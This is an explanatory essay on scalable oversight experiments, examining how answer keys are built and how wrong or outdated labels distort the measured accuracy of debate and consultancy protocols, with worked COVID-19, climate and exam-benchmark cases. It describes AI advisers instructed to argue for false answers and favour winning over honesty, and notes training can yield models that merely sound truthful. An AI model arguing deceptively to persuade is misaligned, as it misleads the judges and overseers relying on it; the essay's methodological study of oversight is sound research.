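# What counts as ground truth in oversight research on contested and evolving science

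## How oversight experiments decide which answers are correct

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems that know or can do more than the people or weaker AI models checking them. Researchers design oversight protocols, fixed procedures meant to help a judge evaluate an AI system's answer, and test them in experiments. The result is usually the percentage of the judge's verdicts that match an answer key. The key has one label per question, recording the answer that counts as correct. Researchers commonly call these labels the ground truth.

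Hardly anyone will dispute which answer is labeled correct for a question about the plot of a short story. For a question from contested or fast-moving science, the label may reflect one paper, the position of an official body, the majority view of specialists, or what anyone could have known in a particular month. The percentage of answers scored as correct depends on which of these the experimenters chose.

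Oversight research is needed because of how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people rate a model's outputs and training favours the kind they rated highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this method will produce models that sound truthful but may not be. A good oversight protocol would improve the ratings, but each protocol has to be tested, because extra arguments can mislead raters as well as inform them.

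In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) point out that researchers want oversight protocols for problems that have no other source of truth, because if they had one they would train models on it directly. But without such a source, nobody can measure whether a protocol led to the correct answer. Irving and Askell therefore proposed starting in domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, and later researchers have mostly followed them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) warn that there will be no ground truth once models surpass expert knowledge, and then report judge accuracies of 76% for AI models and 88% for humans, scored against the labels of a reading test. Testing on known answers is reasonable because it reveals a protocol's mistakes, but it assumes that a protocol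 that works on those questions will also work when nobody knows the answer.

### Debate, consultancy and sandwiching

Researchers have most often tested debate in this way, a protocol that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks one. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, so that an opponent can expose a debater's false claims. Michael and colleagues tried this with people in all the roles. Debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, read a science fiction story and argued over a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. Judges picked the answer marked correct in the answer key 84% of the time.

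That figure needs a comparison, and the same experiment included the usual one, consultancy. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong in half of the sessions, while the judge asks questions. Here the judges scored 74%. Consultancy imitates a bad case of human feedback, in which the only help available may be misleading. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that it also has the structure of everyday use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Consultancy is easy to beat, because a judge who believed every consultant would score exactly 50% and, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts, stronger consultants push judges' accuracy down. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore call it a weak baseline in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and add a harder one, in which the judge answers without help.

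In both protocols, the experimenters use the answer key to grade the judge's verdicts and to decide which debater counts as honest and which consultants count as deceptive. If a label is wrong, they assign these roles backwards and record that a judge persuaded by the facts was deceived.

Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a broader experimental design that can include debate. The name refers to the AI model's ability at some task, which falls between that of a group of non-experts and that of a group of experts. The non-experts use the protocol under study to try to get reliable answers from the model, and may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts believe they have succeeded, the experts examine the results. The experimenters then revise the protocol and repeat the cycle, hoping to find one that works the first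 time without experts. Cotra's example was whether people without clinical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice when it has absorbed outdated and debunked research as well as sound research.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this type, run at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers left out the experts and scored the non-experts against an existing answer key, a simplification that later researchers have kept. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU draws largely on practice papers for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. They could question an AI assistant by chat in any way they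 liked, which the researchers regarded as a trivial protocol and a starting point.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

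People and model together did better than either alone, which is what the design needed to show. The sample was small, with four participants per task after Bowman and colleagues removed one from each group for scoring too well without help (84% and 89%). They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which no one could do in the situation the experiment represents. The 90% for MMLU in the bottom row is the test makers' guess at what a committee of experts would score, so this sandwiching experiment used an estimate and an answer key in place of experts. An expert reviewing the work could have objected that a question was badly worded or had no single answer, but scoring against a fixed key doesn't allow for that objection. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that they limited themselves to unambiguous questions.

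### Where an answer key comes from

What an answer key measures depends on how it was made. For example, the COVID-19 debate experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. An experimenter could label this claim "true" on at least five different grounds, and the label would mean something different in each case.

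Ground truth is most secure when experimenters build the answer into the task. In a prototype that Irving and Askell built, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it. At the end, each debater could reveal one pixel. The experimenters knew the answer because they had chosen the photograph. A passage hidden from the judge can also determine the answer. To test the mask claim this way, experimenters would write a story in which a laboratory compares the two kinds of mask, and "true" would mean that the surgical masks do better in the story, regardless of how real masks perform.

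Even these answer keys contain doubtful labels. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, to rate each keyed answer afterwards. The debaters found it entirely arguable in 10% of cases and probably or definitely incorrect in another 3%. From these ratings, they estimate that a judge with full knowledge would score about 92.5%, so nearly half of the gap between their judges' 84% and a perfect score may be due to the questions. They add that the true ceiling could be higher, because participants can sometimes guess the intended answer while thinking it wrong. They had in effect asked judges to make such guesses, by telling them to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem beforehand by keeping only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. This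 filtering leaves fewer doubtful labels in the key, but it also removes the questions on which people disagree.

An exam key rests on the authority of the specialist who wrote it. MMLU has such a key, as does GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If the mask claim appeared in an infection-control exam, "true" would mean that the examiner, presumably following that year's textbook, gives the mark for it. Such sets suit oversight experiments because specialists agree on the answers to questions that non-specialists find hard. However, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that models' scores on GPQA and QuALITY largely track general capability, with correlations of 77.7% and 88.8%. Unless the experimenters hold the models fixed, a higher score may therefore come entirely from a more knowledgeable model rather than from the protocol.

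Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In some tasks, the judge could not read the article the questions were about. The others were exam, mathematics and logic tasks. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. Compared with answering without help, debate improved their accuracy on the hidden-article tasks but made little or no difference on most of the others. Debate probably helped more with hidden articles because debaters could give the judge information it lacked and quotations it could trust. This is discouraging for contested science, because the best evidence for debate comes from tasks in which a single text settles the answer. Debaters arguing about masks can also quote papers, but the papers may disagree.

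Some experimenters take each label from a single document. Rahman and colleagues' labels go back to journal articles. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected true statements on ten scientific and technological topics from sources such as NASA, and wrote a plausible false counterpart to each. No specialist checked the statements. Their human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate, and did not improve after consultancy. Labels of this kind are evidence-relative, meaning they record whether a stated body of evidence supports the claim. Labeling the mask claim "true" would mean that a particular article supports it, and that article may have tested just two fabrics and one size of particle. One of Carro and colleagues' true statements is that the consultancy firm McKinsey expects between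 2,000 and 5,000 operational quantum computers by 2030. That label is correct if McKinsey published the estimate, even if there turn out to be only fifty such computers in 2030.

A consensus label counts an answer as correct if specialists as a group accept it. Irving and Askell proposed debates between two domain experts before a layperson, on questions whose answer the two debaters, or their field, agree about. They described the result as "only approximate truth", good enough for informative experiments. One informal trial asked whether two classes of computing problems, known as P and BPP, are probably equal. Nobody had proved that they are, but the word "probably" made the question one about expert opinion. Under a consensus label, "true" for the mask claim means that most infection-control specialists, or a body speaking for them, accept it on a given date.

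Finally, experimenters can leave the answer key blank until new evidence arrives. Irving and Askell drew an analogy with forecasting tournaments, in which organisers score people's probabilities after the events have happened. For masks, the experimenters would choose a forthcoming trial and the outcome that counts, record the judges' verdicts now, and fill in "true" or "false" when the results are published. No one knows the answer while the judge deliberates, which brings the experiment closer to the situation oversight is meant for. However, the wait may be long, and the trial will only add one more paper to the evidence.

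### What makes a question usable

Irving and Askell listed nine conditions for the questions in a debate experiment. The experimenters must know the true answer independently of the debate. The false answer must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and a complete proof must be too long to fit into the debate, since otherwise one side could write it out. The judge must be able to check some facts. The debaters' behavior, such as taking extra time to invent a lie, should not reveal who is lying. There must be enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically meaningful results. The last two conditions, which are desirable more than necessary, are that the questions engage known human biases and resemble the real questions in science, ethics and elsewhere for which people will want AI.

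They did not expect one experiment to meet all nine conditions, and they noted that a question must be neither too hard nor too easy. In contested science, the sharpest conflict is between the first condition and the last two. Carro and colleagues report from experience that topics on which people hold strong prior beliefs often lack an objective ground truth. They say this is why most debate experiments avoid such topics, and why their own uses subjects such as exoplanets and supercomputers. Rahman and colleagues did choose such a topic, COVID-19, and screened claims using criteria adapted from these conditions, removing vague and outdated claims, among others.

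### Four ways a label can fail

Such screening has to catch several kinds of fault, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. The simplest fault is a false label, which conflicts with facts that a careful annotator could have established at the time. For example, an annotator might misread the article on masks and record that cloth masks performed better. A second annotator would probably notice the error.

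An outdated label matched the evidence when someone recorded it but no longer does. Suppose the answer key dates from a month when the only laboratory comparison favoured surgical masks, and better comparisons later reversed the result. The label accurately reflected the evidence at the time, but if the masks have not changed, it was wrong about them from the start. A judge or debater who relies on the later work will lose marks. Claims about a particular moment, such as the current number of cases, go out of date because the facts change. Dating the label helps in both situations.

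Two people can agree on every fact and still give opposite verdicts on an ambiguous claim. "Homemade cloth masks" covers both a folded T-shirt and three layers of tightly woven cotton, and blocking aerosols may refer to what the wearer breathes out or breathes in. Similarly, one of the general beliefs that Carro and colleagues treat as correct is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A participant who counts printed organ tissue will agree, while one who has in mind a kidney fit for transplant will not, and will be counted as holding an erroneous belief. Rewording can fix a claim like this, but adding annotators can only reveal that they disagree.

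The remaining case is a question that is still open. The mask claim could be reworded to say, unambiguously, that over one winter, bus drivers who wear three-layer cotton masks catch more respiratory infections than bus drivers who wear surgical ones. If no one has run the trial, or if two good trials conflict, the claim is either true or false but nobody knows which, so the experimenters' answer key is a guess. A more careful annotator or a clearer sentence would not change that. A judge who considers the matter evenly balanced has read the evidence correctly but can earn no credit on a true-or-false test, while a judge who confidently picks a side will match the key or miss it by luck.

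## A COVID-19 debate experiment traced from claim to score

Rahman and colleagues wanted to know whether debate still helps when judges already have strong opinions, so they took their questions from the COVID-19 pandemic. They surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and kept 68. Half held mainstream views on the disease, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work.

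In each session, a judge read one claim, marked it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of argument followed, in which the judge could ask questions. In both debate and consultancy, every adviser was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to put winning ahead of honesty. The judge then answered again. After discarding incomplete or rushed work, the researchers had 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, drawing on a pool of 121 claims. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the key.

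| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate produced a net gain of 31 correct answers in 448 sessions, while consultancy left the judges slightly less accurate. Judges first answered each claim without help, so the debate result can be compared with their own earlier answers as well as with consultancy.

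The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025 reports a benefit of up to 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics. Those are the gaps between final scores under debate and under consultancy. Both groups scored about seven points higher after debate than on their own first answers. The sceptics' 4.7-point gap could easily be chance (p = 0.2), and a direct test of whether debate's advantage differed between the groups was also inconclusive (p = 0.13).

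The gap for mainstream judges is large because consultancy made them less accurate. They corrected a wrong first answer in about 15.5% of sessions under either protocol, but they abandoned a correct one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Judges who started out unsure were the easiest to mislead. Among those who had the right answer but rated their confidence at 40 or lower, 40.7% abandoned it after consultancy and 11.8% after debate.

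Rahman and colleagues also break the consultancy results down by whether the consultant was right. Their counts imply that judges finished on the correct answer in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with an incorrect one. Sceptics resisted incorrect consultants better than mainstream judges did, finishing on the correct answer 47% of the time compared with 29%. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy therefore largely reflects how badly judges do when their only adviser is wrong half the time.

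Sceptics' first answers were only two to four points less accurate than those of mainstream judges, a surprisingly small gap given that the researchers had chosen the groups for their opposing beliefs and had used GPT-4o to match claims to the survey questions. Some of the claims probably had little to do with those beliefs. Someone can distrust vaccines, for example, without having an opinion on the claims that flight has allowed bats to evolve protection against viruses or that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure.

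### From a news paragraph to a label

The 121 claims came from a dataset for testing automatic fact-checking systems. Wang, Harwood and colleagues (2023) describe how they built it in *Check-COVID*, and one of their examples closely resembles the mask claim in the debate experiment.

A program first searched six news outlets, including The New York Times and the BBC, for passages that report a research finding and link to the journal article. It kept a passage only if the article was in CORD-19, a large collection of coronavirus papers. A graduate student then saw the news paragraph beside the cited article's abstract and wrote a short claim based on the paragraph. In this case, the claim was that cloth masks offer much less protection against infection than medical masks. For about a fifth of the dataset, students instead approved a sentence taken directly from the news.

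Next, the student wrote an opposite claim, that cloth masks are as effective as medical masks, and picked out the sentences in the abstract that supported the first claim and refuted the second. In the debate experiment, the correct answer for judges was "true" if the abstract supported the claim and "false" if it refuted the claim.

Eight students did this work, four from natural language processing and four from the life sciences. Reviewers checked every annotation and asked for revisions, and Wang and colleagues proofread all the claims. After these checks, few labels are likely to rest on a simple misreading of an abstract. But because each annotator wrote different claims, the researchers could not calculate how often annotators agreed, and the number of remaining errors is unknown.

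These labels are relative to a very small body of evidence. "True" means that certain sentences in one abstract support the claim. The procedure did not require anyone to look for other studies of cloth masks, or to read past the abstract to find out who wore the masks and for how long. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CORD-19 probably contains many other abstracts relevant to any given claim, and warn that fact-checking results are "entirely dependent on the source of truth used".

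A claim and its hand-written opposite can both be false. If cloth masks are slightly worse than medical masks, for example, it is false that they offer much less protection and also false that they are just as effective. A better study could overturn the label on the first claim without making the second true, so anyone updating the answer key would have to check both separately.

The refuted claims were not necessarily ones that anyone was making. The paragraphs came from well-regarded news outlets, so a refuted claim is usually a student's reversal of something a journalist had reported, rather than a rumour that scientists had investigated. Although the students were told to avoid words such as "not", about 32% of the refuted claims they wrote contain "not" or "no", compared with 10% of the supported ones. Rahman and colleagues later screened for wording that gave away the label in this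 way.

*Check-COVID* has a third label, "not enough information". Wang and colleagues created it by pairing a claim with a sentence from the same abstract that the annotator had not chosen as evidence. For the mask claim, this might be a sentence on how many hospitals took part in the trial. The label is right for that pair, because the number of hospitals has no bearing on which mask works better. But the rest of the abstract may settle the claim, so the label doesn't show that the science is unsettled.

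Wang and colleagues left these examples out when they tested a system that worked from whole abstracts, because the original abstracts always contained enough evidence. The debate experiment used only true and false claims. The experimenters could not have used the third category to identify which claims scientists regarded as open.

### Which claims reached the judges

*Check-COVID* contains 1,009 claims labeled as supported or refuted. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o check claims against six criteria, then made the final selection by hand. One criterion excluded claims whose truth depends on the date, such as case counts or facts that were true in 2020 but may not be now. Judges therefore don't lose marks for knowing about a later change. But the experiment also cannot show whether debate helps a judge notice that newer research has superseded an accepted answer, which an overseer in a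 fast-moving field would often need to do.

A filter of this kind catches claims about changing facts more easily than claims whose evidence is changing. One claim that passed is that "stealth transmissions" (infections passed on by people without symptoms) play only a minor role in the spread of COVID-19. The wording does not tie the claim to a date, but the evidence about it kept growing throughout the pandemic. GPT-4o had to decide whether a claim was suitable but did not have to compare its label with later studies, so a claim could pass even if its label matched the original abstract and no later research.

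With a true/false format, every verdict can be scored clearly, a judge who guesses should be right half the time, and each of the two debaters has an answer to defend. But a judge who thinks the evidence is too thin to decide must still choose one. Judges could express doubt through their confidence ratings, and debate did better than consultancy on the Brier score, one measure of how well confidence matches correctness. The accuracy figures ignore those ratings, so a judge who chose "true" with 51% confidence counts the same as one who was certain.

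Wording can also turn an uncertain question into one with a definite answer. Another of the claims is that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, is "consistently effective" in improving the prognosis of hospitalised patients. If some trials found a benefit and others did not, "consistently" would make the claim false, even if scientists were still unsure whether the drug worked. "Men often have higher levels of antibodies" is biased towards being true, because a few studies could be enough to justify "often". Such phrases make labels easier to defend, but they replace the question doctors were arguing about, whether the drug helps, with an easier one.

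### Sources chosen to fit the key

Rahman and colleagues used the answer key to assign sides and score verdicts, and also to determine what evidence the advisers could cite. For each claim, they assembled a pool of web sources in which reliable sources supported the key's answer and misinformation supported the other answer.

The researchers took the top 15 Google results for each claim and had GPT-4o expand the short extracts into longer passages. Reliable sources were plentiful, but finding misinformation often required searching untrustworthy websites or lower-ranked results. This may be partly because the students' reversals produced some false positions that hardly anyone had defended in public.

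The aim was to be realistic. People who look up a health claim online find good and bad sources side by side, and a debater with nothing to cite would have been easy to dismiss. But the arrangement also gave the advocate of the answer marked correct better material. Judges could not read the underlying articles, but the advisers were told to give the web address of every source they used. A judge could therefore side with a debater who cited a medical journal over one who cited an obscure website without following the argument.

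Sources were central to these exchanges. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the methods of persuasion, and both detected conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates, far more often than any other method. Some of the seven-point gain may therefore come from judges recognising reputable sources, and the experiment has no condition to separate this from the effect of debate.

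A wrong label biases the debate as well as the score. The debater defending the truth has to rely on sources the researchers collected as misinformation, while the opponent can quote respectable ones. A judge who follows the better-sourced case will then agree with the wrong label, and the session will count as a success for debate.

Even with a perfect answer key, the experiment would provide little evidence about disputes in which both sides can cite peer-reviewed papers. To study those disputes, experimenters could give both debaters the same search results without sorting them by answer. Debate might well do worse, since judges could no longer use source quality as a shortcut, but the result would be more informative about contested science.

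### Who judged the debates

All 68 judges did their consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then selected 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This kept out careless participants, who add noise, but it also meant that the debate judges were a selected group who had already practised, while the consultancy results include everyone's first attempts.

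The ten-point difference between the protocols therefore combines the effects of debate, selection and experience. A judge who had spent an hour with AI consultants, some arguing for false answers, may have become warier of AI arguments in general. That wariness would have helped the judge in the debates even if the debate format had no effect.

On their first answers, the debate judges scored 63.2% and the consultancy judges 61.4%, which suggests that the selected group did not know much more about COVID-19. The debate judges may still have been better at weighing arguments, which a first answer does not measure. Their rise from 63.2% to 70.1% is safer to rely on than the ten-point gap between protocols, because it compares the same people before and after debate. But these 51 judges, who each judged about nine debates, were attentive, and less attentive judges might gain less. Randomly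 assigning judges to protocols would have made the ten-point gap much easier to interpret.

### AI judges and climate claims

Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI models as judges. In one version, they gave GPT-4o a description of a real participant, including age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and asked it to judge as that person. These simulated judges scored 78.5% after debates whose debaters also had the description, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a description. The researchers suggest that such judges could help supervise the most advanced models.

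It isn't clear why the descriptions should improve accuracy, given that nearly half of the human sessions came from sceptics. After consultancy, the descriptions brought GPT-4o's verdicts closer to the human judges', raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. After debates, agreement was similar with descriptions (66.1%) and without them (67.9%). GPT-4o had also screened the claims, expanded the source material and argued both sides, so an error it shared with the answer key could have gone unnoticed at every stage.

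To see whether the results extended to another divisive subject, the researchers took 184 claims from Climate-FEVER, a dataset that Thomas Diggelmann and colleagues released in 2020. Diggelmann's team collected claims about climate change from the internet and compared each with five sentences from Wikipedia. They labeled a claim "disputed" if at least one sentence supported it and another contradicted it. This label comes closer to recording disagreement than anything in *Check-COVID*, but it is still a rough measure. Two sentences may conflict because a claim has one correct part and one incorrect part, even if climate scientists all agree about both.

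The debate experiment had no category for disputed claims. Rahman and colleagues list 146 of the climate claims as true and 37 as false, which is one short of their total. They must have either excluded the disputed claims or labeled each one true or false. Excluding them would have removed the part of the dataset most relevant to contested science, while relabeling them would mean that disagreement recorded by the original annotators is missing from some labels. Because most of the claims are listed as true, a judge who answered "true" every time would score about 80%. An accuracy of 75%, which would be respectable on a balanced set, would be worse than that.

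GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, were the judges in this test. On both subjects, a correct consultant raised their accuracy and an incorrect one lowered it sharply, while debate gave steadier results. GPT-4o's accuracy also depended on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first, which shouldn't matter to a judge weighing the evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, only AI models judged the climate claims. According to the published abstract, debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10% with human judges across both subjects, so people seem to have judged climate claims by then too.

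### A key that the experimenters wrote themselves

Carro and colleagues also found that debate helped and consultancy did not. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. They built their own answer key of 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten subjects that most people know little about, so its quality depends partly on how well they understood those subjects. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement is that the government restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it was still funding exploratory research.

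The debate judges started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed, and wrote the false statements to fit that belief. The judges' score rose 16 points to 57.6% (p = 0.028), more than twice the seven-point gain in the COVID-19 experiment, but they also had more mistakes to correct. They finished well below the 70.1% that the COVID-19 judges reached.

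This experiment avoids some of the earlier one's difficulties. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody brought habits from previous sessions. The debaters, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had an advantage over the judges because they knew more about the subjects, not because they had privileged access to information about the answers.

The key still influenced the arguments. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with the general belief behind the assigned statement. Whoever defended the statement about exploratory research had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed, even though Concorde carried passengers for decades. The rule had a sensible purpose, to stop the debaters from drifting towards the same position in different words. But it also made the debater on the false side defend a second, more blatant falsehood, and some judges may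 have rejected the statement for that reason alone. A debater free to defend only the narrow claim about policy could have been harder to beat.

Judges who had learned something general about supersonic flight should also have done better on other questions about it. In a separate test, Carro and colleagues asked judges about a different statement on the same topic after the debate. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that carries over, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result gives no statistical support for that claim. The judges may have learned which of two statements to pick without changing their view of the subject.

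Combining individual judges' answers by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When panels of similar judges deliberated, judges who held a correct minority answer gave it up more often than judges who held a wrong one corrected it. Diverse panels showed the reverse pattern. The original proposal for debate assumes that the truth has an advantage in argument, but here that advantage depended on who was judging.

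Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate beat consultancy for every AI judge, but this is an easier test than improving on the judge's own first answer. When a judge already agrees with the answer key 85% of the time, the quality of the key matters more, because some of the remaining disagreements may be cases where the judge was right and the researchers had written a false or badly worded statement.

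## What wrong labels do to a measured gain in accuracy

Debate raised the COVID-19 judges' measured accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the answer key, from 63.2% to 70.1%, a gain of 6.9 points. True accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the facts, can differ from measured accuracy when the key contains wrong labels. Nobody has established the label error rate, e, for the claims in that experiment. If one label in ten is wrong (e = 0.1), the measured gain could correspond to a true gain of 8.6 points, 2.9 points or zero, depending on how the judges responded to the mislabeled claims.

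### Errors unrelated to the verdicts

An annotator who now and then clicks the wrong button will mislabel claims more or less at random. Judges are then as likely to be right about a mislabeled claim as about any other. On a true-or-false test, a verdict can match the key in two ways. The judge and the label may both be right, which happens in a(1 − e) of cases, where a is true accuracy. Or both may be wrong, which happens in (1 − a)e of cases. Adding these gives

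measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

A protocol that raises a leaves the first e unchanged, so

measured gain = true gain × (1 − 2e)

If 10% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.1), the measured gain is 0.8 times the true gain. A measured gain of 6.9 points then means a true gain of about 8.6, from 66.5% to 75.1%. Random errors shrink the measured gain of a helpful protocol and, on average, create no gain for a useless one. If half the labels were wrong, the answer key would be no better than coin tosses, and no protocol would show any gain.

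By the same equation, a judge who is always right scores 1 − e, or 90% in this example. A judge who scores higher must agree with some of the wrong labels, and one who scores 95% agrees with at least half of them. A rising score near 1 − e may therefore mean that the judge is learning the key's mistakes.

When a question has more answer options, a wrong verdict is less likely to match a wrong label. If there are four options and judges' errors are spread evenly over the three incorrect ones, a wrong verdict will match a wrong label a third of the time, and the multiplier rises from 0.8 to about 0.87. For free-form answers, the multiplier is close to 1 − e, or 0.9.

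### Errors that the judges come to share

In contested science, a label is often wrong for a reason, and the same reason may mislead the judge. To allow for this, divide the claims into two groups. Among the correctly labeled ones, which make up 1 − e of the total, let c be the rise in the share of verdicts that match the key. Among the mislabeled ones, let d be the corresponding rise. In the second group, every verdict that moves toward the key moves away from the facts, so it counts as an improvement in measured accuracy and as a deterioration in true accuracy:

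measured gain = (1 − e)c + ed

true gain = (1 − e)c − ed

Subtracting one from the other gives

true gain = measured gain − 2ed

The correction includes a factor of 2 because a verdict that switches to match a wrong label is scored as a gain of one when it is really a loss of one. If 10% of claims are mislabeled and debate moves judges 20 points toward the key on those claims, the correction is 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4 points, and the true gain is 2.9 points instead of 6.9. If debate moves judges 34.5 points toward the key on those claims, the true gain is zero.

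A shift of 34.5 points may not be extreme. Suppose that before the debate the judges were right about 66.5% of the claims in each group. They would then have agreed with the key on 33.5% of the mislabeled claims. Adding 34.5 points brings that agreement to 68%, slightly less than their overall agreement with the key after debate. So the whole gain would disappear if debate made judges agree with the key about as often on mislabeled claims as on the other claims.

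Judges may also have believed the error before the debate began. If so, they might agree with the key on 63.2% of mislabeled claims before the debate and 70.1% after it, the same rates as on correctly labeled claims. Then d is 6.9 and the true gain is 5.5 points, and no one could tell from the verdicts which labels were wrong.

Labellers, debaters and judges can easily share an error because they draw on the same sources. Suppose an early drug trial reaches the wrong conclusion and receives wide coverage. An annotator reads its abstract and labels a claim accordingly. The judge remembers the headlines. The AI debaters' training data included both the paper and the headlines, and a web search returns them again. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment the connection was even closer, because they had sorted the debaters' sources by the answer in the key. d would be positive even if everyone did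 their job carefully.

Debate might instead expose the error. One debater could point out that the trial had only 30 patients and that a larger one found the opposite. If judges moved 20 points away from the wrong labels, the true gain would be 10.9 points, four more than the experiment recorded, because the experiment would have marked judges wrong on the questions where debate helped them most.

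### When the better protocol gets the lower score

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random, the measured difference between two protocols is on average 1 − 2e times the true difference, so the better protocol still scores higher unless at least half the labels are wrong. Errors that the judges share with the labels can reverse the order. One protocol's true lead over another is its measured lead minus 2e times the difference in how often their judges agree with wrong labels. Suppose that debate scores 72%, another protocol scores 70% and e is 0.1. Debate is actually worse if its judges agree with wrong labels more than 10 percentage points more often than the other protocol's judges do.

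Debate's lead over consultancy in the COVID-19 experiment was 10.1 points. If one label in ten were wrong, correcting the labels would reverse that lead only if the debate judges had agreed with the wrong labels over 50.5 points more often than the consultancy judges. That is hard to believe, because about half the consultants were arguing for those same labels. Correcting the labels cannot reverse a lead greater than twice the label error rate, because the difference in agreement cannot exceed 100 points. The risk of reversal is greatest when similar protocols score within two or three points of each other.

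### How often experts' answer keys are wrong

Whether 10% is a reasonable guess depends on how often experts write wrong answers. The most closely examined answer key belongs to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), written by the exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, with the contributors, describes how they assembled it. Contributors first tried their questions on leading AI models, and only questions the models failed went forward.

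This rule makes the exam hard, but it also favours wrong labels. If a contributor's answer is wrong and a model gives the right one, the model is counted as failing and the question goes forward. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. If contributors gave wrong answers for 2% of the attempts, and the models matched almost none of those answers, about 1,400 of the 13,000 would be mislabeled. That would raise the error rate from 2% to about 11% before human review.

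The next reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they did not have to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes, according to an earlier version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the chemistry and biology answers with the published literature. About 29% were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

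The makers replied with lower figures. They had recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve an apparently random sample of 200 questions in each of two rounds, and from this they estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public answer key. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions put disagreement at about 18%. That figure rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count against a question, and the makers attribute much of the gap with FutureHouse to this difference in counting. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the answer.

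That is a good reason not to trust a lone dissenter. They also argue, less convincingly, that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders often cannot confirm from the literature. This explains why a reviewer might wrongly reject a correct answer, but it also means that the label rests on one person's word. Both sides also counted disagreements rather than errors, and the reviewer may be the one who is mistaken. If e is between 18% and 29% in these subjects, a judge who was always right would score between 71% and 82%.

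In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed the whole exam, using outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by their own staff. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because, for example, experts disagreed or nobody available had the right knowledge. Some of the revisions corrected only a question's notation or the accompanying explanation, not its answer.

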